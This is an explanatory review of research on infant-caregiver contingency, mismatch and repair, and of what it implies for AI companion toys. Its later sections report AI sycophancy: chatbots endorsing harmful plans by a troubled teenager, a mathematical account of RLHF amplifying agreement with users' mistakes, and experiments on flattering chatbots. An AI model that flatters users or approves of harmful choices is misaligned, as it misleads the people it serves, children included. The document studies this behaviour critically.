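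Mothers' self-contingency was usually lower in the insecure groups. For example, mothers of future disorganized babies looked at and away from their babies less predictably. Similarly, one study in Grochowska and Kmita's review found, in two samples of 192 and 126 pairs, that children whose mothers' looks, sounds and touches had been less predictable in infancy later had less self-control. So a partner's predictability may matter as well as how often they respond.

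The mothers' behaviour also differed between groups. Half the mothers of babies later classified as disorganized loomed into the baby's face for at least 30 of the 150 seconds, compared with 12 percent of the mothers of babies later classified as secure. Mothers who smiled or looked surprised while their babies were distressed tended to have babies with more signs of disorganization. The resistant group more often showed a pattern the researchers call "chase and dodge", in which the baby turns away and the mother follows with her own head. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they tried several ways of measuring each behaviour, and some differences appeared with only one of them.

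The study has other limits. The researchers ran 36 tests in each of three comparisons, including two that linked the baby's own voice and touch. They found six, five and nine significant differences, when chance alone would produce about two each time, but their statistical method could not estimate the size of the effects. Most of the mothers were well educated, and two and a half minutes is a small sample of a relationship. An average over that time also hides how quickly a pair recovers after falling out of step. *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* examines that recovery in 58 pairs.

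Beebe and colleagues compared group averages, which also limits what their paper can show about the midrange hypothesis. If half the mothers of insecure babies responded far too much and the other half far too little, their average would look normal and the comparison would find no difference. Conversely, finding higher contingency in one channel and lower contingency in another does not show that the middle is best in either. The paper therefore neither confirms nor rules out the curve that the vocal study found.

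### How later summaries overstate it

Later summaries often leave out these complications. *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance* (Provenzi, Scotto di Minico and colleagues, 2018), a systematic review of research on mother-infant interaction, cites Beebe's work as showing that moderate contingency predicts secure attachment. The 2010 paper makes a weaker claim, that "more contingency is not necessarily better". The stronger version may come from the paper's introduction, which describes earlier research as converging on an "optimum midrange model". But the paper's results vary by partner and channel, and they give no sign that too much responsiveness from the mother is a problem.

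Provenzi and colleagues also cite studies in which more contingency went with better outcomes. Their review treats contingency, synchrony, matching and repair as separate processes, and they complain that researchers often use the terms interchangeably. That makes the evidence on either side hard to combine, since a study of "synchrony" and a study of "contingency" may have measured quite different things.

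### When observers rate very responsive mothers

A larger study, *Maternal responsiveness and sensitivity reconsidered* (Bornstein and Manian, 2013), found a clear curve relating how contingently mothers responded to their babies to how sensitive they were rated overall, though not to children's outcomes. The researchers filmed 335 European American mothers at home with their babies, who were about five months old. They calculated each mother's contingency from the timing of her own and her baby's behavior, and had her overall sensitivity rated separately. They then compared the two using spline regression, which allows the slope of a line to change along its length.

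Mothers' rated sensitivity rose with contingency until their responses were just reliably more frequent than chance would produce. Beyond that point, more contingent mothers were rated less sensitive. The best-rated mothers were therefore far from answering everything. In 2003, Hane, Feldstein and Dernetz had found a similar curve with 35 mothers of four-month-olds. The most sensitive mothers showed moderate coordination when they spoke at the same time as the baby without interrupting.

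The outcome in both studies was a rating of the mother, so neither shows that the babies of very contingent mothers fared worse. Observers might find a mother who responds to everything intrusive and give her a lower rating. Sometimes they would be right, because a baby who looks away may need a rest, and a mother who takes this as an invitation to interact has misread the baby. But part of the curve may reflect the raters' idea of good mothering.

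This curve and the research on attachment do not together show that very contingent mothers have less secure children. Even if very contingent mothers are rated less sensitive, the correlation between sensitivity and security is only 0.24. Most of the variation in security is unrelated to rated sensitivity, so these mothers' children could be as secure as any others. Researchers would need to measure the children's security to find out.

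### High contingency as a sign of anxiety

When very high contingency accompanies insecure attachment, it may be a symptom of trouble in the relationship. Jaffe and colleagues interpreted very tight coordination as vigilance, in which partners who find an exchange new, difficult or threatening monitor each other closely to make it more predictable. In Science News' *Babies may thrive on wordless conversation*, Jaffe suggested that some babies ease their anxiety about such exchanges by timing their sounds rigidly, while others stay out of them.

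An adult equivalent is an employee who watches a bad-tempered boss's face throughout a meeting. Her expressions may follow his very closely, but that is because of his temper, which would not improve if she were told to look at him less.

Two findings support this interpretation. In the 2010 study, the unusually close tracking came from the babies, whose mothers' touch was becoming rougher. In the vocal study, coordination with the stranger predicted attachment to the mother just as well as coordination with the mother did. A stranger who met the baby for a few recordings can hardly have caused that attachment. More probably, the baby came with a temperament or expectations that also affected the relationship with the mother.

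High contingency could still cause some harm itself. Beebe and colleagues suggest that midrange coordination leaves more room for initiative and uncertainty. They also cite Dale Hay's (1997) proposal that a baby who has to pay too much attention to a partner has less attention left for the rest of the world. This mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by changing how contingently an adult responded and then following the child.

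György Gergely, who proposed the switch in contingency detection at three months, and Orsolya Koos (2001) suggested a different explanation for disorganized attachment, one kind of insecurity. They suggested that it develops when a baby has a great deal of control over the mother's responses and then suddenly loses it. They seated six-month-olds beside their mothers with a barrier between them, so they could see each other only in a mirror. The mother interacted normally for two minutes, kept a still face for two and then resumed. Babies who were later disorganized spent more time than secure babies testing their own movements in the mirror, even before the still face began. However, the experiment did not measure whether their mothers were erratic at home. Beebe and colleagues looked for both unusually high and unusually low contingency in mothers of future disorganized babies, and found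 only unusually low contingency.

### A machine that never misses a turn

These studies do not show that a perfectly responsive AI companion would harm a child. The imaginary toy that answers every babble and is otherwise silent has a contingency of 1, which is outside the range these researchers observed. The downward part of the curve is based on data from mothers, and it might continue that far, level off or not apply to machines at all.

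If tight coordination is mainly a sign of anxiety, there is even less reason to extend the finding to a toy, which answers promptly because its maker programmed it to. But if the problem is that constant replies crowd out a child's own initiative, a toy could cause it too. A two-year-old who gets an answer every time she murmurs over her blocks may stop murmuring or building.

A talking bear communicates mainly by voice, but Beebe and colleagues did not include the mother's voice in their 2010 analysis. The vocal study is more relevant, but it measured how a four-month-old with no words and a partner coordinated their sounds and silences. A conversation with a four-year-old also depends on what each partner says. The attachment outcomes in all this research concern the child's tie to a caregiver, not to a toy.

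Evidence that responsive parents are good for children does not show that a perfectly responsive companion would be too. Promptness is only one part of sensitivity, and toys do not care for a child all day, as the people in the research on parenting programmes did.

The midrange studies do not provide a target response rate, so a maker has no basis for programming a toy to ignore, say, one remark in five. Random silences would also bear no relation to what the child needed. Researchers could learn more by giving families versions of the same companion that reply at different rates, then observing how long children play, how often they start something themselves and how much they talk to the people around them. The case is already stronger for letting the toy stay quiet when a child is absorbed in something or turns away, because a sensitive caregiver notices when a child doesn't want an answer.

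## Mismatch and repair between infants and caregivers

Even sensitive caregivers often fall out of step with their babies because they misread a signal, respond a moment late or want to do something else. A mismatch is a moment when child and partner are in uncoordinated states, such as when the child is upset and the adult is cheerful. Repair is their return to a coordinated state. Edward Tronick, an American developmental psychologist, has long argued that babies learn from repair how to cope with stress and whether they can rely on other people. If he is right, a child might miss some of this learning with an AI companion that never fell out of step with her.

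### The mutual regulation model

Tronick's mutual regulation model treats a caregiver and baby as a single system in which each keeps adjusting to the other. Young babies can do a little to calm themselves, such as looking away or sucking their fingers, but they depend on adults for the rest. Suppose a father is tickling his four-month-old daughter:

1. She has had enough, and she signals this by turning her head and stiffening.
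2. Her father takes this for part of the game, or notices a second too late, and keeps tickling. They are now mismatched.
3. The mismatch is slightly stressful for her, because what he is doing is not what she needs.
4. One of them adjusts. He might stop and lower his voice, or she might suck her fingers until she is ready for more.
5. She looks back at him and he smiles, so they are matched again.

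A cycle of mismatch and repair may take only a few seconds. *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels*, a 2022 paper by Mitho Müller, Tronick and colleagues, calls the small stresses of mismatch "micro-stressors". They are common because caregivers misinterpret signals, babies have few ways to make themselves clear, and the exchange moves fast.

According to the model, a baby who goes through many successful repairs comes to feel that she can affect what happens, that she and her partner can recover from a bad moment, and that she can trust him. She also gradually learns to calm herself in ways that at first worked only with his help. A baby whose repairs usually fail learns to expect failure and to distrust her partner.

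Researchers cannot observe a four-month-old's sense of trust directly, so they have to infer it from her behavior. In *A two-person neuroscience perspective on parent-infant dyadic expansion of consciousness*, Procissi, Capelli and colleagues, including Tronick (2026), acknowledge that researchers have tested the model only to a limited extent, largely because it is hard to measure two people influencing each other in real time.

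### Where the 30 percent figure comes from

Popular accounts often say that healthy pairs are in step only about 30 percent of the time. The website Narcissus and the Child, for example, describes them as "perfectly synchronised" for that share of the time and cites a 1989 review by Tronick in *American Psychologist*. One of the review's main sources was a study in which Tronick and Jeffrey Cohn filmed 54 mother-baby pairs, 18 each at three, six and nine months.

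Tronick and Cohn measured both matching, in which mother and baby did the same kind of thing at the same time, and synchrony, in which each changed their behaviour in relation to the other. Older babies and their mothers were more coordinated, but pairs spent only a small proportion of their time coordinated. The 30 percent figure roughly summarises the matching results, so it is wrong to describe it as time spent "perfectly synchronised".

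Tronick's group had developed a coding system for this kind of research, called Monadic Phases, which combines gaze, voice, facial expression, head position and posture into a few broad categories (Fantasia, Galbusera and colleagues, 2019, *Rethinking Intrusiveness*). A baby who studies her own hand while her mother smiles at her is in a different category from her mother, so the pair is mismatched. But neither has done anything wrong, and the baby may be content. The 70 percent of the time that pairs are mismatched is therefore not all failure or distress.

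The percentage also depends on the coding rules. *Effectiveness of an Attachment-Based Intervention Program in Promoting Emotion Regulation and Attachment*, a pilot study of adolescent mothers, sorted each partner's emotion into positive, neutral or negative. This produced six kinds of mismatch, including a neutral baby with a positive mother. Müller and colleagues counted a baby quietly watching her smiling mother as matched, so the same moment could be a mismatch in one study and a match in the other.

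Some matching also happens by chance. Suppose a mother is cheerful 60 percent of the time and neutral the rest, while her baby is cheerful 20 percent of the time, neutral 60 percent and upset 20 percent. If neither paid attention to the other, both would be cheerful 12 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.2) and both neutral 24 percent (0.4 × 0.6), so they would match 36 percent of the time.

The figure varies with the behaviour measured. Provenzi and colleagues describe a study in which pairs spent 22 percent of the time in coordinated vocal exchange when the infants were four months old and 34 percent at seven months. So 30 percent is not a constant of healthy relationships or a target for parents or toy designers.

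### The still-face procedure

Everyday mismatches are too brief and varied to study easily, so Tronick and his colleagues designed the still-face procedure to create a large one. In the standard version, a baby sits in a booster seat facing the caregiver, usually the mother, and they play without toys for two minutes. At a signal, the caregiver turns her head aside and silently counts to ten. She then turns back and looks just above the baby's head for two minutes without speaking, gesturing or changing her expression. In the final two minutes, called the reunion, she plays normally again.

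Tronick, Heidelise Als, Lauren Adamson and colleagues published the first study in 1978. The babies greeted their mothers as usual, then became serious and wary when the mothers did not respond. They tried repeatedly to restart the exchange, and when that failed they turned away and looked withdrawn. The researchers thought the babies were receiving contradictory messages, because a mother who sits facing her baby seems ready to interact, but her blank face shows that she is not.

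A 2009 meta-analysis by Judi Mesman and colleagues, summarised in *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm* (Graham, Blissett and colleagues, 2018), confirmed that babies smile less, look at the adult less and become more upset during the still face. At the reunion, they are still less cheerful and more upset than at the start. Mesman and colleagues also found that babies with more sensitive mothers stayed more cheerful during the still face. Babies who were more cheerful and less upset during it were more likely to be securely attached at one year.

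The reaction appears at different ages and in different places. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, tested 84 babies no more than four days old, who looked away and cried more during the still face. They did so again when retested about a day later. Children in their second year react too, and *Regulation During the Second Year* found that they also approached their mothers and spoke to them more. In *Universality without uniformity*, three-month-olds in rural Ecuador looked away from an unresponsive experimenter even more than babies in the German city of Münster did.

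According to Scientific American's *Ed Tronick and the "Still Face Experiment"*, fathers, strangers and even adults on television can produce the still-face effect, but objects do not, however interesting. Babies vary a good deal in their responses. In *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry, and maternal anxiety*, which used a smartphone version of the procedure, 68 percent of babies showed the expected change in positive emotion and 53 percent in negative emotion.

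Babies also seem to help with repair. In *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges*, Bourvis, Singer and colleagues (2018) recorded 121 pairs of mothers and babies aged three or six months. The babies' vocalising changed markedly during the still face and remained different in the reunion, while their mothers' speech changed little. The researchers concluded that babies actively try to restore the exchange from three months. This is plausible, but they counted crying as vocalising, so some of the change may have been distress.

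The still-face experiment shows that babies expect people to respond to them and are bothered when people stop. But the adult is told not to respond during those two minutes, so nothing the baby does can restore the interaction. Evidence about repair has to come from the reunion afterward or from ordinary play.

### Repair and later attachment in 58 pairs

Müller and colleagues used the reunion to test whether quick repair predicts secure attachment. They studied 58 mothers and their babies in Germany. Twenty-two of the mothers had an anxiety disorder, and 14 of those had more than one. The other 36 had no current or past psychiatric diagnosis. The babies were just under four months old on average at the still-face session and about 19 months old at the strange situation.

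Coders classified each mother's and baby's behaviour second by second. They counted a match when the mother was smiling and playful, or at least watching the baby and speaking warmly, while the baby smiled or watched her. The time to repair was the number of seconds from the start of the reunion to the first match. It averaged 8.9 seconds but ranged from 0 to 109, and nine pairs did not match in the two minutes.

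In the strange situation, 37 children were secure and 21 were insecure (13 avoidant, 7 disorganized and 1 resistant). Müller and colleagues report that, at any moment in the earlier reunion, pairs that had not yet matched were 48 percent less likely to achieve this repair if the baby later became insecure rather than secure. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 72 percent.

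A separate analysis predicted attachment from the time to repair and the mother's diagnosis. Each extra second raised the odds of insecure attachment by 4.2 percent, and an anxiety disorder multiplied the odds by more than five. Odds are not the same as probabilities, however. The study's coefficients imply these chances of insecure attachment:

| Mother | First match immediately | First match after 10 seconds |
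|---|---|---|
| No anxiety disorder | 14% | 20% |
| Anxiety disorder | 47% | 57% |

In this model, a mother's anxiety disorder made insecurity about three times as likely, while a ten-second delay in repair made a much smaller difference. The analysis also left out the nine pairs in which repair failed most clearly, because they never matched and so had no repair time to record.

Müller and colleagues then examined stress in an overlapping group of 39 children at age five or six, 28 of whom had been secure and 11 insecure. Each child played on a carpet with an unfamiliar child of the same sex while their caregivers filled in questionnaires. A researcher put an attractive toy between the children, and later a clown came in, told a story and invited them to play. The researchers took three saliva samples from each child to measure cortisol, a hormone that often rises under stress.

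Children who had been insecurely attached had more cortisol on average than secure children (1.52 nanograms per millilitre compared with 1.15), and attachment explained about 4 percent of the variation. Müller and colleagues call the higher cortisol increased reactivity, but the difference between the groups did not change significantly from one sample to the next, so the insecure children seem to have had higher levels throughout rather than a stronger reaction to the clown. Cortisol also fell across the three samples in the children as a whole, so the clown may not have been very stressful.

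The follow-up compared cortisol with attachment but did not test whether slow repair in infancy predicted cortisol five years later. It therefore does not show that repair affects childhood stress through attachment.

### Depressed and anxious mothers

Few other studies have examined repair. Provenzi and colleagues found only four among the 82 in their 2018 review. In one of them, Corinna Reck and colleagues observed 62 mother-infant pairs and found that those with depressed mothers repaired mismatches less often and took longer to return to a positive match.

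Another of the four studies linked repair to babies' physical response to stress. During the still face, a baby's body normally reduces the nerve signals that slow the heart. Babies who showed this response had repaired mismatches with their mothers about once every 6 seconds in the earlier play episode, compared with about once every 10 seconds for babies who did not.

Babies of depressed mothers still react when a face becomes unresponsive. Graham and colleagues pooled seven studies and found that these babies' behaviour changed during the procedure in much the same way as other babies' did. However, the babies of depressed mothers showed more positive emotion during the still face itself, perhaps because they had learned to work harder for their mothers' attention or to calm themselves by smiling. This finding needs confirming, because it was the only significant difference in nine comparisons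 of how the two groups behaved in each episode, and the researchers could not get data from four other eligible studies.

The findings on anxiety are less consistent. Provenzi and colleagues describe a study of 71 pairs in which mothers' anxiety predicted time spent mismatched better than depression or parenting stress did. In another study, pairs with anxious mothers took no longer than others to reach their first synchronised state. Müller and colleagues found that an anxiety disorder did not significantly predict the time to the first match after accounting for attachment. Slow repair therefore may not explain why anxious mothers' children were much more likely to be insecurely attached.

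### Whether babies need mismatches

Müller and colleagues argue that perfect matching would be undesirable as well as impossible, because it would deprive babies of small stresses to practise on. Their data do not test this. Pairs already matched when the reunion began got the best possible score, although they had no mismatch to repair at that point. If anything, the study favours pairs that spent less time mismatched.

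Counting repairs has the opposite problem, since a pair has to fall out of step before it can recover. If each mismatch lasts three seconds, a pair that falls out of step 20 times in two minutes makes ten repairs a minute and spends half its time mismatched. A pair that falls out of step only twice in that time makes one repair a minute and is almost always in step. A high repair rate could therefore mean that a pair recovers well, or only that it often falls out of step.

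To test whether mismatch itself is useful, researchers would have to compare babies who rarely experience it with babies who experience it often and recover quickly. They would also have to rule out other explanations. For example, a baby who is easily upset might take longer to settle at four months and behave differently in the strange situation at 19 months, whatever his mother does. Müller and colleagues say that their study cannot establish causes, and they urge caution because the sample was small and the analyses complex.

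They cite Beebe's 2010 study as finding that moderate contingency predicted secure attachment, while high and low contingency both predicted insecure attachment, though its results varied by partner and channel. In their view, moderate contingency consists of mismatches that a pair quickly repairs. But contingency differs from matching, since a mother who frowned every time her baby smiled would be highly contingent but never match the baby's expression.

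Sharing happy moments may also be a separate skill from recovering from distress. Simply Psychology's *Mother-Infant Synchrony* summarises a study of 77 pairs in which mothers followed their babies' lead more after a still face. Coordinated positive emotion also increased, but this was not associated with a faster recovery from distress. In a study that Grochowska and Kmita review, mothers' responsiveness was closely correlated with how cheerful their babies were before and after the still face, but not with how upset the babies were. Müller and colleagues' measure cannot separate the two skills, because even a mother who comforted her crying baby well would not be counted as matching until the baby stopped crying.

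Some evidence links quick recovery from mismatches to better outcomes, but these studies provide no evidence that adding mismatches to a baby's day would help.

### Neglect, unpredictability and fear

Mismatches are normal when they are brief and mild and the pair usually recovers, but neglect does not fit that description. When a neglected baby signals, a suitable response takes longer than a few seconds to come, and it may never come. Procissi and colleagues argue that children in institutions can go without coordinated exchanges for so long that their development suffers. The still-face experiment is a poor guide to that experience because the mother starts responding again after two minutes.

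Unpredictable care is harmful because a baby cannot learn how to bring about repairs, even if some occur. For example, crying may bring comfort one day and anger the next. Beebe found less predictable gaze in mothers whose babies were later classified as having disorganized attachment, which fits this pattern.

A caregiver who frightens a baby puts him in a worse position, because the person he would turn to for comfort is the one who alarmed him. The attachment researchers Mary Main and Erik Hesse proposed in 1990 that this conflict underlies disorganized attachment. A parent who loses her temper may later repair the relationship, but the fright is not the kind of small stress that helps a baby.

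Intrusive behaviour is hard to distinguish from ordinary play. One coding manual defines it as acting regardless of what the baby is doing. Fantasia and colleagues point out that mothers pull, poke and shake babies in games that the babies enjoy, so no single action is always intrusive. They analysed four filmed episodes with three-month-olds in detail and found that it mattered whether the mother left room for the baby to take a turn and whether she prepared him for what was coming. A mother who holds out her arms and says "Up?" before lifting her baby gives him a chance to take part. Four episodes cannot show how common these patterns are, but they do show why counting actions such as pokes would be a misleading measure of intrusiveness.

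### Mismatches and errors

When an AI toy mishears a child, she can often restore the conversation by repeating herself. This resembles mismatch and repair with a caregiver, with the important difference that the toy has no aims of its own. Suppose a three-year-old wants to keep digging in the sand and her father wants to go home. They understand each other but are mismatched because their aims conflict. To repair the mismatch, one of them has to give way, or they have to agree on a compromise, such as one more sandcastle. The child can learn that her father wants things too, that her protests affect him without always succeeding, and that they can disagree and still be friends.

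When a toy mistakes "bear" for "pear", the child repeats the word and the conversation continues. She may learn to speak more clearly or to keep trying. Both are useful, but she does not have to consider anyone else's wishes, because the toy has no aim that conflicts with hers.

Parents also misread children's signals, which is one of the main causes of mismatch in Tronick's model. His early papers called mismatches "interactive errors". But a parent who has misunderstood can often tell from the child's face that something is wrong and will try again. Fantasia and colleagues stress that coordination is joint work, in which each partner's behaviour shapes the other's. If a toy cannot tell that a child is frustrated, the child has to do all of that work herself.

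A maker could give a companion something closer to an aim, for example by instructing it to end the game at bedtime even if the child objects. The child would then have to deal with a real disagreement, although the aim would come from her parents or the maker. When a companion mishears her, there is no such disagreement, so the research on repair gives makers no reason to build in errors.

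## The difference between responding to a child and agreeing with a child

A companion that ends a game at bedtime, over the child's objections, has disagreed with her without ignoring her. Critics of AI companions often blur that difference. In a single paragraph of *Are AI Toys Safe for Children?*, Suskind worries about toys "designed to be ever-agreeable" and about children who come to expect "complete responsiveness and endless patience". These are opposite problems with contingency. A toy that answers instantly and never tires follows the child's acts too closely, while one that approves of whatever she does follows them too loosely, because its approval doesn't depend on what she did. Simply making the toy less contingent might fix the excessive responsiveness but worsen the indiscriminate approval.

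### Timing and evaluation

The complaints are compatible because they concern two kinds of contingency. Contingency of timing is whether a response comes promptly after the child's act and not otherwise. Contingency of evaluation is whether approval or disapproval varies with what the child said or did. The subtraction that measures contingency in babies gives the contingency of timing, and a similar one gives the contingency of evaluation:

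evaluation = P(praise given a kind act) − P(praise given an unkind act)

Suppose a toy answers 98 percent of a child's turns and speaks up in 2 percent of the stretches when she is quiet. Its contingency of timing is 0.96, close to the maximum. If it also praises 95 percent of her kind acts and 93 percent of her unkind ones, its contingency of evaluation is only 0.02. The table compares this toy with three other imaginary partners.

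| Partner | Answers a turn | Speaks unprompted | Timing | Praises a kind act | Praises an unkind act | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable toy | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 95% | 93% | 0.02 |
| Busy father | 60% | 10% | 0.50 | 40% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Discerning toy | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 60% | 2% | 0.58 |
| Scolding toy | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The father misses four turns in ten, but his praise is a better guide to which acts are kind. If the child does as many kind things as unkind ones, about 95 percent of the father's praise follows a kind act, compared with just over 50 percent of the agreeable toy's. Disagreeing more often doesn't solve the problem by itself, because constant disapproval, like the scolding toy's, gives the child no more information than constant approval.

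Evaluation is harder to measure than timing because somebody has to decide which acts were kind. A boy snatching his own truck back from his sister is hard to judge, even for a parent who saw it happen. Much of what a child says also calls for no judgment. If she says she had toast for breakfast, a toy that neither praises nor corrects her has not made an error.

Most tests of agreeable chatbots cover only their responses to bad ideas. Children and Screens describes one by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, who posed as a troubled teenager to ten chatbots. Three supported a plan to date an older teacher, four supported dropping out of high school, and nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. Those answers are alarming in themselves, but Clark's results don't include sensible plans for comparison, so they can't show how much the chatbots'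 approval depended on whether a plan was good.

### Compton and Nagendran's case for contingent AI

Compton and Nagendran (2026) give the fullest version of the complaint about approval in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*. They object to "noncontingent approval", which stays much the same whether a person's behaviour is effective, harmful or somewhere in between. Drawing on B. F. Skinner's work on how consequences shape behaviour, they argue that people learn to joke, apologise and disagree by seeing how others react. If a chatbot praises every draft of an apology, the person writing it doesn't learn which draft would mend the friendship.

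Compton and Nagendran give the example of a user who tells an AI system that it did a poor job, without saying why. A sycophantic system apologises and thanks the user for the feedback, while a contingent one says, much as a colleague might, that it is willing to improve but needs to know what went wrong. They want the system to be equally specific about success, so that a user whose apology works learns why. They also say explicitly that avoiding sycophancy does not mean making AI punitive.

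Some researchers use "contingent" to mean what this section calls contingency of evaluation. Researchers who film mothers and babies mostly measure how one partner's behaviour follows the other's from moment to moment. The two groups are largely studying different things, so a designer who read both literatures might wrongly conclude that one group warns against very high contingency while the other calls for more of it.

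Compton and Nagendran also sketch how to build such a system. One model would propose several replies, and a second would predict how each was likely to affect the conversation, for example by making the other person defensive or more open. The system would use those predictions to help choose a reply. The second model would have to learn from records of how speakers affected each other, rather than from ratings of single replies.

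Their paper is a perspective, so it offers an argument and a research agenda but no experiment. It focuses on adolescents, who are refining skills such as handling rejection and deciding how much to confide in a friend. A four-year-old may only just be grasping that other people can hold false beliefs, and would get little from being told she sounded defensive. Compton and Nagendran acknowledge several risks, including systems that criticise too much or misjudge the manners of other cultures, and users who learn to please the machine instead of people. That last risk applies to small children too, because a child who works out what earns praise from her bear may have learned nothing about how people will respond to her.

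### How training on human preferences produces sycophancy

Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict text, and then people compare pairs of its replies and choose the one they prefer. The developers use those choices to build a reward model, a program that scores new replies as the raters might have. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring replies. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

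Compton and Nagendran attribute sycophancy to what raters judge. Raters choose the reply that seems more helpful, polite or empathetic, and have no particular reason to consider what would happen if the user acted on it. Agreeable replies therefore tend to score well, and the model learns to avoid friction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when this happens. In the idealised version of the training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

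old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If replies that agree with a user's mistake tend to earn more than replies that correct it, training makes agreement more common.

A made-up example shows how a mild preference can become a strong tendency. Suppose raters choose a reply that goes along with a mistake over one that corrects it 62 percent of the time. In the statistical model that developers commonly use, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. Suppose the language model agreed with such mistakes 30 percent of the time before this training stage. Afterwards, it will agree 41 percent of the time with β at 1 and 76 percent with β at 4.

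The size of the change also depends on how mixed the model's replies were before training. A model that almost never agreed with a mistake has few agreeable replies for the training to amplify. So it may well correct a child who says that two and two make five, but it is more likely to flatter a child who says that her drawing is the best in the world, because it has no settled answer to that claim. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, but their central result holds for any measurable feature of a reply, which could include excessive praise for a drawing.

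In their experiments, agreement often earned a higher reward. They also derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it. This keeps sycophancy at its level before that training, which may not be low enough for a toy. A toy maker that rents a commercial model usually can't change how its developer trained it, but it can write instructions that discourage sycophancy and test whether they work.

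### Sycophantic AI and adults' relationships

Constant approval from a machine could also affect how a person feels about other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,075 adults in the United States. In the longest, 1,364 people either were assigned no chatbot or had 12 sessions over three weeks discussing personal dilemmas with one. One version of the chatbot affirmed the user's views, another challenged them and a third stayed neutral. The researchers picked topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

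People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group that gap was only 0.13. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

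In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need a little more effort to make themselves understood. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one as the version they most wanted to continue with. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was more useful.

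All three versions replied whenever the user wrote, so the experiments varied approval but not promptness. This supports treating the two separately. But the experiments didn't test the kind of AI that Compton and Nagendran recommend, which would approve of good plans and object to bad ones. The neutral version avoided taking sides, and the challenging version routinely questioned people's views.

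Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were adults with years of experience with friendship. A child under six might be more susceptible to a toy's approval because she has less experience to judge it against, though spending much of her day with people who tell her no might protect her. The results can't show which matters more.

### Conflict between parents and toddlers

Toddlers often disagree with their mothers. Deborah Laible and colleagues watched 60 mothers and their children for 50 minutes in a laboratory when the children were 30 months old, and for 90 minutes at home at 36 months. According to HealthDay's *Mother-Child Bond Affects Quality of Conflict Resolution*, the pairs clashed about 20 times an hour on average, with a range from five to 55. At the average rate, a child would have about ten conflicts with her mother in half an hour but might have none with an agreeable toy.

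The number of conflicts between a mother and child seems to matter less than how they handle them. Health24's *Mom kid clashes not a bad thing* (2012) reports Laible as saying that the number was unrelated to the quality of the relationship. Lehigh University's *Gaining insight into the “terrible twos”* reports that mothers and children in secure relationships more often compromised, gave reasons and reached a resolution. The researchers contrasted this with "aggravation", which meant threats or insistence without an explanation.

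Suppose a two-and-a-half-year-old refuses to put on her shoes. Her father can repeat "Shoes on!" more and more loudly, or he can say that the ground is wet and let her choose which shoe goes first. Both responses require her to wear the shoes, but the second gives her a reason and some say in how she does it. Laible thinks children may use what they learn from such exchanges, including how to argue their side, with other children.

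The study doesn't prove that constructive conflict makes children secure. Children with difficult temperaments had more conflicts, and their conflicts were less constructive, so some of the influence probably runs from child to parent. The mothers also supplied the information on temperament and security. Still, the results favour a companion that explains itself and looks for a compromise when it has a good reason to refuse. They give a maker no reason to programme a quota of refusals.

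### Praise that carries information

Preschoolers can notice whether praise depends on merit. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (2018), Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues had 40 children aged four and five each trace two shapes, and then hid the tracings in envelopes. The children watched films of two teachers judging another child's six tracings, three good and three bad. One teacher called all six great. The other, in an equally friendly tone, called the good ones great and the bad ones okay. The experimenter then told each child that each teacher had praised a different one of the child's two tracings. When asked which tracing was best, 72.5 percent of the children chose the one the selective teacher had praised.

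The selective teacher praised less often, so the children may have simply valued rare praise. To test this, Asaba and colleagues showed 23 four-year-olds the selective teacher and a new one who praised only the bad tracings. Both teachers gave three compliments, and 17 of the 23 children still favored the teacher whose praise matched the quality of the work.

On the subtraction above, the selective teacher scores 1, the teacher who praised everything scores 0, and the one who praised only bad work scores −1. These contrasts are much starker than a child would meet at home, and the children could see for themselves which tracings were good. When children can't check, they may be more trusting. Asaba and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even school-aged children tended to accept praise for someone's drawing although several other people disagreed. A four-year-old might therefore discount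 a toy's praise for an obvious scribble but believe the same toy when it calls her singing perfect. The experiments also don't show that she would keep track of a toy's praise as she does a teacher's.

The wording of praise matters as well as its timing and accuracy. UC San Diego's *Kids Praised for Being Smart Are More Likely to Cheat* describes an experiment in China, also reported by Education Week (2017), in which researchers played a guessing game with 300 preschoolers, some as young as three. After a practice round, they told some children "You're so smart" and others "You did well that time", and gave the rest no praise. When the researcher left the room during the next round, 60 percent of the children in the "smart" group peeked at the answer, compared with 41 percent and 40 percent in the other two. A child who has just been told she is smart may feel she has a reputation to protect.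 The experiment covers one kind of cheating minutes after one remark, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of such praise.

Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues (2013), in *Parent Praise to 1- to 3-Year-Olds*, filmed 53 children at home with their parents at 14, 26 and 38 months. They counted process praise, which is praise for effort, strategy or actions, such as "You worked hard on that". Children who had heard a larger share of process praise were more likely at seven or eight to believe that people can improve their abilities and to welcome challenges. This is a correlation in a small sample, and parents who praise effort may encourage it in other ways too.

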